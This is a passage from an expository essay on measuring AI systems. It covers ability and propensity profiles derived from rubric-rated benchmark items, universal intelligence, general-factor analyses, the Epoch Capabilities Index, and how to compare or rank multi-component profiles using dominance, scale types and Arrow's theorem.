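Some of their other results suggest that it might do quite well. In one variation, the predictor added up the 19 ratings with fitted weights, which reduces each item to a single difficulty for a given model. It scored 0.85 for GPT-4o on familiar benchmarks, compared with 0.88 for the main predictor. Another variation used only six of the ratings and did almost as well on new benchmarks (0.742 against 0.747). A third used only how unusual an item was, how long it took and how hard it was to guess, none of which is a cognitive ability. It still scored 0.74 on familiar benchmarks, achieving about 70% of the full set's improvement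 over guessing.

Most of the improvement over average accuracy in these results seems to come from describing the items, which someone who preferred a single ability score could do too. Burden and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, because an overall success rate also ignores task difficulty. One ability per model still might not be enough, because the fitted weights can differ between models. For example, a model that is unusually bad at logic would have a larger weight for logical demands.

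### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, combined rubrics like those of Zhou and colleagues with Burden and colleagues' Bayesian inference. They began with 18 abilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash separately rate about 19,500 items from 22 benchmarks. They dropped two abilities because the two raters hardly agreed on them.

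They then merged the remaining 16 abilities into eight. If every item that requires a lot of one ability also requires a lot of another, no pattern of results can show which one an agent lacks. The merged abilities may still be different, and a better set of items could separate them.

To combine the margins, they used a soft minimum, which can behave like either kind of rule:

$$z=\alpha-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{-\tau m_k}\right),\qquad P(\text{success})=\sigma(z)$$

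Here $n$ is the number of abilities the item requires, and $\alpha$ raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the formula averages the margins. As $\tau$ grows, the lowest margin counts for more. If $\alpha$ is 0, Robot A's chance of success falls from 73% when $\tau$ is close to 0 to 42% when $\tau$ is 1, and approaches 27% as $\tau$ grows further. Robot B's chance stays at 73% because its margins are equal.

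Prunty and colleagues chose $\tau$ by simulating 20 agents with known abilities and checking how well their method recovered those abilities. For the worst-recovered ability, the correlation between true and estimated scores was 0.61 when they averaged the margins, 0.76 with $\tau$ at 1 and 0.72 with $\tau$ at 2, so they settled on 1. But they used the same value to generate the simulated results and to analyse them. As they acknowledge, the simulation shows that the method can recover profiles if the rule is true, but it doesn't test whether real systems follow the rule.

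From one system's results, we can estimate the shape of its profile, meaning which abilities are higher than others, but not its overall level, because adding 1 to every ability and subtracting 1 from $\alpha$ leaves every prediction the same. In the simulation, the correlation between true and estimated levels was only 0.12 when each agent had its own $\alpha$, but 0.98 when all the agents shared one. The correlation for shape was 0.92 in both cases. Anyone who uses this method to say that one system is better overall has to assume a shared $\alpha$.

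For each ability, the method produces a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each possible score is, given the results. Prunty and colleagues report the distribution's average and a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true score, if the assumptions hold. The range is wider when few items test the ability or when its effects are hard to separate from another ability's.

The profiles of six systems from Google and OpenAI had similar shapes. Average scores were highest for semantic memory (5.6), social cognition (4.1) and language (4.0), and lowest for planning (2.0), instrumental reasoning (1.2) and object permanence (0.3). The largest exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 4.25 for planning, while no other system scored above 2.4.

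If all profiles have the same shape, a single number is enough to rank the systems, and the study's own application comes close to this. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for activities such as checking work, coding and building rapport, then used the answers to weight each system's scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities, the same order as in a plain average of their abilities. The weights made more difference among lower-ranked systems. GPT-4o mini, for example, ranked higher than usual for building rapport.

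The profiles may share a shape partly because of the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a demand of 4 for one ability is as hard to meet as a demand of 4 for another. If the object-permanence rubric gives low ratings to difficult items, every system will appear weak at object permanence, which will make the profiles look alike.

The estimates also depend heavily on the formula. The systems had similar success rates on items that involved semantic memory (59%) and instrumental reasoning (57%), because these were mostly the same items. The large gap between the two estimated scores must therefore come from how success changed as each demand rose, interpreted through the soft minimum.

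The study doesn't test whether profiles predict performance at work. Employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it a task required, so the suitability scores aren't probabilities of success. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which systems to try out.

### From abilities to attitudes

In all these formulas, more of an ability can only help. An agent can have too much of an attitude, however, as when an assistant is so committed to a plan that it ignores a cancelled flight. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, adapt item response theory to propensities, which are systematic tendencies such as risk aversion or a bias towards one colour. They give each item an ideal band with a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

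$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

The constant $A$ makes success certain in the middle of the band, and the slope $a$ is larger for narrow bands. One item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, but a very cautious agent would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. The band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, an agent at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about half the time, and one at 2 succeeds about 17% of the time.

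Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 follow rubrics to set the bands for four propensities. They then prompted models from six families to lean one way or the other, using easy questions so that a lack of ability wouldn't affect the results. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and abilities together predicted it better than either alone.

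Their colour items come close to measuring a desire. A model has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot contains $100. If the blue pot contains $101, even a slight preference for red leads to a mistake, but if it contains $200, only a strong preference does. So before testing any model, we know from the amounts how strong a preference each item can detect.

We could rate items for intention in the same way. Here are some for the travel assistant that has chosen a Tuesday flight, with invented ratings from 0 to 5:

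| Item | Commitment needed | Booking skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| A Monday flight appears that is £2 cheaper | 1 | 0 |
| The booking site crashes, but another site works | 3 | 1 |
| The booking site crashes, and only telephone booking works | 3 | 4 |
| The user tells the assistant to book by telephone | 0 | 4 |

An assistant that fails only the last two items probably lacks skill. One that fails the second and third but passes the fourth probably lacks commitment. We would also need items that an overly committed assistant would fail, such as one where a Monday flight is £300 cheaper, and we would have to rate those with a band.

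The raters must assign these numbers without seeing the results. If they rated an item as needing a lot of commitment because assistants often gave up on it, we couldn't use weak commitment to explain why assistants gave up. Language models can do the rating, but it would be sensible to use at least two from different developers and drop any component on which they disagree, as Prunty and colleagues did.

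Ratings based on how people solve a task may also be wrong for a machine. A rater would give the false-belief test a nesting depth of 2, but a program could pass by always naming the place where Sally last saw the marble. The fraudsters used a similar shortcut when they went to where the reward had last been visible. The test set would need items on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as one where someone has told Sally about the move.

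The woman's choice to take her umbrella couldn't separate belief from desire. Items that separate them must vary one while holding the other fixed. The items with coloured pots hold belief fixed by stating the amounts, so an agent that picks the smaller sum is probably not acting on a false belief about the money.

Knowledge can't be a separate score in these formulas, as an ability can, because an agent can't know more than it believes. A measurement layout can represent this dependence, since Burden and colleagues use an arrow and a formula to link components when one depends on another. The layout could estimate which statements an agent believes, then infer which of them it knows from whether they are true and how reliable their sources are.

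## When is a single number enough?

Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems for workplace tasks. The profiles had much the same shape, so a plain average gave the same top two systems as each of the 18 weightings they used. If AI systems in general are like this, then one premise of the argument for profiles, that components vary independently, is false. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence challenges another premise, that no set of weights is privileged, because its weights come from mathematics rather than the tester's choice.

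### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is a weighted total:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

An environment $\mu$ is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 13 bits counts for an eighth as much as one that needs 10.

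A program that can only play chess gets a low score because it earns rewards in very few environments, while an agent that learns from its rewards does fairly well in many. In principle, the formula applies equally to a person, a crow or a computer. Nobody has to decide whether memory matters more than planning, because each ability counts for as much as it helps the agent earn rewards.

The main objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the formal theory, on the reference machine that runs the program. Suppose a maze takes 3 bits to describe in one language and 5 in another, while a card game takes 5 bits in the first and 3 in the second:

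| | Weight in first language | Weight in second language | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Card game | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If we count only these two environments, A scores 0.119 and B scores 0.053 in the first language, and the scores are reversed in the second. A programmer can write a translator between any two general-purpose languages, so the lengths never differ by more than the length of the translator. But even a 10-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Someone could also design a language in which a favourite game has a one-bit program. That game would then have at least half the total weight, and a program that played only that game would look highly intelligent.

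Armstrong and Mindermann had to exclude contrived languages from their results about simple explanations, and a defender of universal intelligence can do the same. But many reasonable languages remain, and they don't all give the same weights.

Another objection is to giving more weight to success in simple environments. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, and it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple environments should count for more. A hospital, for example, has no reason to care more about how an assistant performs in a simple maze than on a complicated ward.

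Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because although we can keep finding shorter programs for an environment, we can't in general prove that we have found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. A single number for today's systems has to come from ordinary test results.

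### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, accounts for the pattern. In the simplest version of his theory, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the general factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Here is an invented example for a group of AI models:

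| Test (loading) | Coding | Maths | Science | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (0.9) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Maths (0.8) | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Science (0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Vision (0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

A researcher starts with the correlations and works back to the loadings. Here, four loadings reproduce all six correlations, so one factor is enough to explain why the scores correlate. If maths and science had correlated at 0.8 instead of 0.56, we would suspect that they also shared a narrower factor.

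A related method, principal-component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation. In this example, the first component accounts for 67%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the usual range for human tests. At the opposite extreme, every test would measure an unrelated ability and all the correlations would be zero. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls this the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

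### What the benchmarks have in common

Early analyses of AI benchmarks disagreed about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) studied 29 language models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, plus a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns, but according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), size explained only 25% of the differences. Ilić and Gignac thought the scores might reflect achievement more than intelligence, as exam results partly reflect how much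 of the syllabus a pupil has covered.

Later analyses have mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the first component captured about half of the variation in a much more varied collection. It also describes a second, much smaller component that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on this component were good at using computers and completing long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

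The benchmarks rank models similarly even when they test different subjects. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2020 at almost anything. Krakauer tried to remove this effect from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

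### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this pattern to produce a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the basic curve of item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

$$\text{expected score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

The curve compares a model's capability, $C_m$, with a benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets its slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

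A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a range of uncertainty for each. If one model was tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, the program can still compare them through models tested on both. Few other methods can put a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, because new models get nearly full marks on many old benchmarks.

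The zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Here are some of the values that Epoch AI gives:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
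| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

Claude Fable 5 has the highest score of any model released by the end of July 2026, but its range overlaps so much with those of the next few models that the order could easily be wrong. The index is much better at showing the trend. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and treats its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the formula, both rises increase the log-odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions. The order of two models is therefore better supported than a claim that one gap is twice as large as another.

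The ECI also depends on the choice of benchmarks, so a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, so even the best-known single score for AI models now comes with a short profile. A model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

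### An intelligence test with a large gap

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave six models from 2024 adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test for people. The verbal tasks included defining words, and the working-memory tasks included recalling strings of digits. For perceptual reasoning, the models had to complete visual patterns and spot what was missing from pictures. Clinical psychologists scored the answers on the human scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

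| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues summarise the models' scores as at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st for perceptual reasoning. The two exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Flash, at the 82nd percentile for verbal comprehension, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the 10th for perceptual reasoning. Averaging the three scores would give GPT-4o 116, a score we might expect from a fairly bright person with no great weaknesses.

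Later models took a different set of tests, which Galatzer-Levy and colleagues designed to be harder than the human ones. These are the results for three generations of Google's Gemini:

| Test | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Algebra problems in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Similar problems in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing visual patterns | 29% | 62% | 80% |
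| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The two algebra tests give the fairest comparison between words and pictures because they use the same mathematics, and on these the gap has closed. On the other visual tests, the newest model has improved a good deal but still does worse than on the verbal ones. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the models' ability to organise what they see as "largely stagnant", which fits the results up to Gemini 2.5 Pro better than the latest ones. OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4, improved in a similarly uneven way. None of the later models took the Wechsler test in this study, so we don't know their human percentiles.

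### Differences between models and within them

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can exist even when every model is much better at some tasks than at others. If three models score 80, 85 and 90 on a verbal test and 10, 15 and 20 on a visual one, the two tests correlate perfectly, and one number accounts for all the differences between the models. But each model scores 70 points lower on the visual test, which the correlation doesn't show.

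The Wechsler results are a milder version of this. Verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning correlate at about 0.48 across the six models (our calculation from the table), although the scores differ by 79 points on average. Six models are too few to give a reliable correlation, and several perceptual scores are near the bottom of the scale. The sign of the correlation also depends on who else is in the sample. If we added six people who each scored 100 on both tests, the correlation would change from 0.48 to −0.81, because the people would be worse than the models at verbal comprehension and much better at perceptual reasoning.

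Krakauer's data may contain an example of a factor changing with the population. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It captured 80% among seven models released in the next six months, and 64% among four released after that, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer warns that four models can't establish a second factor. Many models were also close to full marks on the older benchmarks by then, which by itself can weaken correlations.

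He also subtracted the first component from scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and even pure noise would give an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual correlations are better evidence. Difficult maths and difficult science were still positively correlated, as were basic arithmetic and coding, while science and arithmetic had a strong negative correlation.

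A general factor doesn't show what causes test scores to correlate. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test results, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain them. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any such capacity. If each test draws on many small processes, and different tests share some of them, the scores will correlate. Abilities may also strengthen one another as they develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history.

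In AI, a general factor could come from differences in developers' budgets. Suppose every developer builds its assistant out of separate programs for coding, maths and vision, and richer developers spend more on all three. The three scores would be correlated across assistants, even though the programs inside each assistant had nothing in common. Epoch AI calls this explanation "contingent", and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single ability governs performance on many tasks. It regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question.

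To find out whether one model has a single underlying capacity, we would have to change that model; measuring more models would not be enough. We could train it only on coding and see whether it also got better at science and vision, or damage parts of its network and see whether all its abilities declined together.

### Is there a general factor for attitudes?

All of these analyses concern abilities, so they don't show whether agents with accurate beliefs also tend to have consistent preferences and stick to their plans. To find out, we would need to give many agents the same tests of each attitude and calculate the correlations between the scores.

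Some models do score high on one measure of an attitude and low on another. When Slocum and colleagues prompted Llama with false claims, it acted on them but often gave them up when challenged. The models Zhou and Ackerman studied had very predictable preferences, but these didn't reliably affect the quality of the models' work. But low stability scores in every model would be compatible with a general factor, just as low perceptual scores are.

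A factor found in attitude scores could again be general ability, because more capable models might be better both at keeping their probabilities coherent and at finding another way to carry out a plan. The number of facts a model knows would also tend to correlate with the number of beliefs it has, because the first can't exceed the second.

### Strong correlations, or one agreed purpose

When components correlate strongly, people can disagree about what matters and still rank most systems in the same order. Suppose four components vary equally and every pair has correlation $r$. One team averages the first two, and another averages the last two, so the teams have no component in common. Their totals correlate at:

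$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

When $r$ is 0.73, the overall median that Epoch AI found for its benchmarks, the totals correlate at 0.84. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the teams will then agree about 82% of the time on which of two randomly chosen systems is better. If $r$ is 0.2, they will agree only 61% of the time. They will disagree more often about systems with nearly equal totals, which are often the ones a buyer has to choose between.

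A single number can be enough even when the abilities it combines are weakly correlated, provided it has a fixed use and everyone who relies on it accepts the weighting. A publisher that needs software to translate manuals could count accuracy for three-quarters of the score and speed for a quarter, then buy the system that scores highest. But the scoring rule has to fit the job. If a system is useless whenever any one ability is too low, as with the parcel robot that can't drive, its lowest score would be a better guide than a weighted sum.

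A single number can become inadequate when the purpose changes. If the publisher also wants the software to check diagrams, a score based on accuracy and speed in translation won't help. A strong correlation between performance on language and vision tasks might justify using the old score, but only if it holds for the systems the publisher is considering. It would be better to try each system on a few diagrams.

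## How can two profiles be compared or ranked?

A publisher that has decided how to weigh accuracy against speed can rank any two translation systems. Without agreed weights, it can still rank them if one is both faster and more accurate. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. This is Dung's condition for saying that one system has more agency than another. Pia's Λ table dominates Finn's because her beliefs score higher for nesting, quantifiers and time span, and the children tie on everything else. We can therefore call her attitudes more complex without deciding how much a level of nesting should count.

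If one profile dominates another, its agent has more of everything the profiles measure, but more is not always better. An agent can be too committed to a plan, for example. Ranking attitudes by quality therefore requires scoring how close each one comes to its best level.

### How often one profile dominates another

Suppose two agents' scores are random, with no ties, and the components are independent. The first agent has a 1/2 chance of being higher on any one component, so its chance of being higher on all $k$ is $2^{-k}$. The second agent has the same chance, so the probability that either dominates is:

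$$2\times 2^{-k}=2^{1-k}$$

That is 12.5% for four components and about 0.003% for sixteen.

Adding more agents doesn't make dominance much easier to find. Among $n$ agents, the average number of pairs in which one dominates the other is $n(n-1)/2^k$. With 100 agents and 16 components, this is 0.15, so we would probably find no dominance among the 4,950 pairs. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that dominance disappears once the number of components rises well above $2\log_2 n$, which is about 13 for 100 agents. Doubling the number of agents raises this threshold by only two components.

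Correlated components make dominance more common. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, use a formula that applies when scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of components has the same correlation $r$. It gives this probability that one of two agents dominates the other:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(Z\sqrt{\tfrac{r}{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right]$$

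Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $r$ is 0.5, the square root is 1 and $\Phi(Z)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the whole expression simplifies to $2/(k+1)$. The last column of this table uses 0.73, the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks:

| Components | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.73 |
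|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 76% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 57% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 12% | 31% |

If AI abilities correlate as strongly as Epoch AI's benchmarks do, dominance could settle more than half of the comparisons between four-part ability profiles. Nobody knows how strongly attitudes correlate. Dominance is even rarer than in the first column when there is a trade-off, as there often is between accuracy and speed.

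It is tempting to relax the condition and rank one agent above another if it is higher on most components. But this can produce a cycle:

| | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Three profiles can form a cycle in which X is higher than Y on two components, Y is higher than Z on two, and Z is higher than X on two. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) reports that a relaxed form of dominance leads to such a cycle in comparisons of people's education, health and housing.

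### One pair of agents, several winners

When neither profile dominates, we need an aggregation rule, which turns each profile into one number. Here are two invented agents:

| | Belief | Desire | Intention | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 19 | A |
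| Sum, with intention counting double | 22 | 24 | B |
| Product | 336 | 500 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | B |

The sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses and the minimum doesn't, as with the parcel robots. If we multiply the scores, raising A's intention from 2 to 4 would double the product, just as raising its belief from 8 to 16 would.

A small change in the weights can erase A's lead on the sum. The agents tie if intention has a weight of 4/3 and the other components each have a weight of 1, and B wins if intention's weight is any higher. If we drew the four weights at random, with every way of dividing the total equally likely, A would win 57% of the time. An evaluator who can't justify one set of weights could report that percentage, which is more honest than saying that A won by 20 to 19.

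### Which rules suit which scales

Some of these results may depend on our arbitrary choice of numerical scale. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much we can change the numbers without losing information.

On an **ordinal scale**, only the order of the scores matters, as with places in a race. We could relabel A's belief score as 6 and leave B's at 5, since A's score would still be higher. A's sum would then be 18, and B would have the higher sum.

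On an **interval scale**, differences between scores matter too, but the zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. We can add the same amount to everyone's score, or multiply everyone's score by the same positive number, without changing what the scores mean.

On a **ratio scale**, such as length, zero means there is none of the quantity being measured. We can change the unit but not the zero.

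Suppose we change the scales for desire and intention for both agents and leave belief and knowledge alone:

| Change to desire and intention | Sum (A, B) | Product (A, B) | Minimum (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **20**, 19 | 336, **500** | 2, **4** |
| Add 10 | **40**, 39 | **8,736**, 4,500 | **7**, 4 |
| Multiply by 10 | 65, **109** | 33,600, **50,000** | **7**, 4 |

Moving a component's zero doesn't affect which profile has the higher sum, because it adds the same amount to both totals. Changing a component's unit can, so we can rely on the sum only if a point is worth the same on every component, or if we have weights that convert one kind of point into another. Ranking by the product doesn't depend on the unit used for each component, but every component needs a real zero. To use the minimum, we must be able to say whether A's 2 for intention is a lower level than B's 4 for knowledge.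 None of these changes affects dominance, because it compares scores only within a component.

People who rank AI models often ignore these conditions. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging scores requires the differences between them to be meaningful, which may not be true for a criterion such as interpretability.

The entries in a Λ table are natural numbers, which can come from any kind of scale, so adding them may not be meaningful. Nesting counts attitude operators, and it has a real zero and an obvious unit, as does the number of quantifier blocks. Time span also has a zero, but its unit depends on how we number the times. Adding the columns assumes that one more operator is worth exactly as much as one more quantifier block or one more unit of time, which nothing in the definition of Λ supports. The counts may also be only ordinal as measures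 of sophistication, since going from one level of nesting to two may be a much bigger achievement than going from five to six.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu refer to an agent's "level" of Λ, but their draft contains no rule for combining the entries. Their table for the agent facing a moral dilemma includes an infinite value. If we added the entries in such tables, all agents with an infinite entry would tie, however much they differed elsewhere. If we multiplied the entries, a single zero would reduce the product of any finite entries to zero. A safer summary is the maximum of a single column, such as the deepest nesting of any attitude, because it compares only counts of the same thing. That maximum is 2 for Pia and 1 for Finn.

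### How similar are two profiles?

Sometimes we want to know how similar two agents are, regardless of which is better. In 1953 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser distinguished three ways profiles can differ. Elevation is a profile's average. Scatter is how far its scores spread around that average. Shape is the pattern of highs and lows that remains after we remove differences in elevation and scatter.

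The usual measure of overall difference is the squared distance, $D^2$, which we get by squaring the difference on each component and adding the results. For A and B it is 9 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 31. We can divide it into parts for elevation, scatter and shape:

$$D^2=k(m_A-m_B)^2+(s_A-s_B)^2+2s_As_B(1-r)$$

Here $m$ is a profile's average, $s$ is the square root of the sum of its squared deviations from that average, and $r$ is now the correlation between the two profiles.

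| | Agent A | Agent B | Contribution to $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation ($m$) | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Scatter ($s$) | 5.10 | 0.87 | 17.9 |
| Shape | Correlation of −0.45 | | 12.8 |

The difference in elevation accounts for less than 1% of the squared distance between the profiles, but it is the only difference the totals reflect. An evaluator who saw only the totals, 20 and 19, would think these agents nearly identical.

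Correlation alone can be just as misleading. A third agent with scores of 5.3, 4.8, 4.7 and 5.2 correlates perfectly with A because their profiles have the same shape. But its squared distance is 21.1 from A and only 1.7 from B. Distance is probably the better guide to which agent the third will behave like, because its highs and lows are tiny.

A profile's shape also depends on where we put the zero on each scale. If we add 10 to both agents' scores for desire and intention, the correlation between A and B goes from −0.45 to 0.99, although the difference between them on each component doesn't change. Both profiles now have two high scores and two low ones because of how we numbered the scales. Prunty and colleagues' rubrics may have made their profiles look alike in the same way. A reference group gives each component a less arbitrary zero, such as the group's average.

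### Treating components as voters

If we trust only the order of the agents on each component, comparing profiles becomes much like running an election. Each component votes by ranking the agents, and we need a rule that combines the votes. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and at least three candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
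2. It produces a single ranking without cycles.
3. If every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the result.
4. The order of two candidates in the result depends only on how the voters rank those two.
5. No voter always gets its way.

Gordienko and colleagues apply this to language models, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as voters. Their data come from HELM, a public set of test results, and cover 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. By majority vote, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Searching through sets of three measures, they found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

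Averaging each model's places in the rankings avoids cycles but breaks the fourth condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history by their average place for accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on time and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, below GPT-3.5, even though neither model had changed. Adding a model in this way reversed the order of two others in 44 of the subjects.

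One way out is to give up the first condition, since real components may never produce the troublesome combinations. For example, majority voting can't produce a cycle if there is an odd number of measures and we can line the models up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. On questions about human ageing, GPT-4 Turbo ranked highest on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time, and the original GPT-4 on length. The models fitted this pattern with the original GPT-4 in the middle, and the original GPT-4 beat each of the others on two of the three measures.

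Gordienko and colleagues checked about 199,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects. Majority voting gave a ranking without cycles in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. The share was 100% for combinations with three measures of accuracy and 81% for those with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority voting therefore works best when the measures largely agree, which is also when a single score loses the least information.

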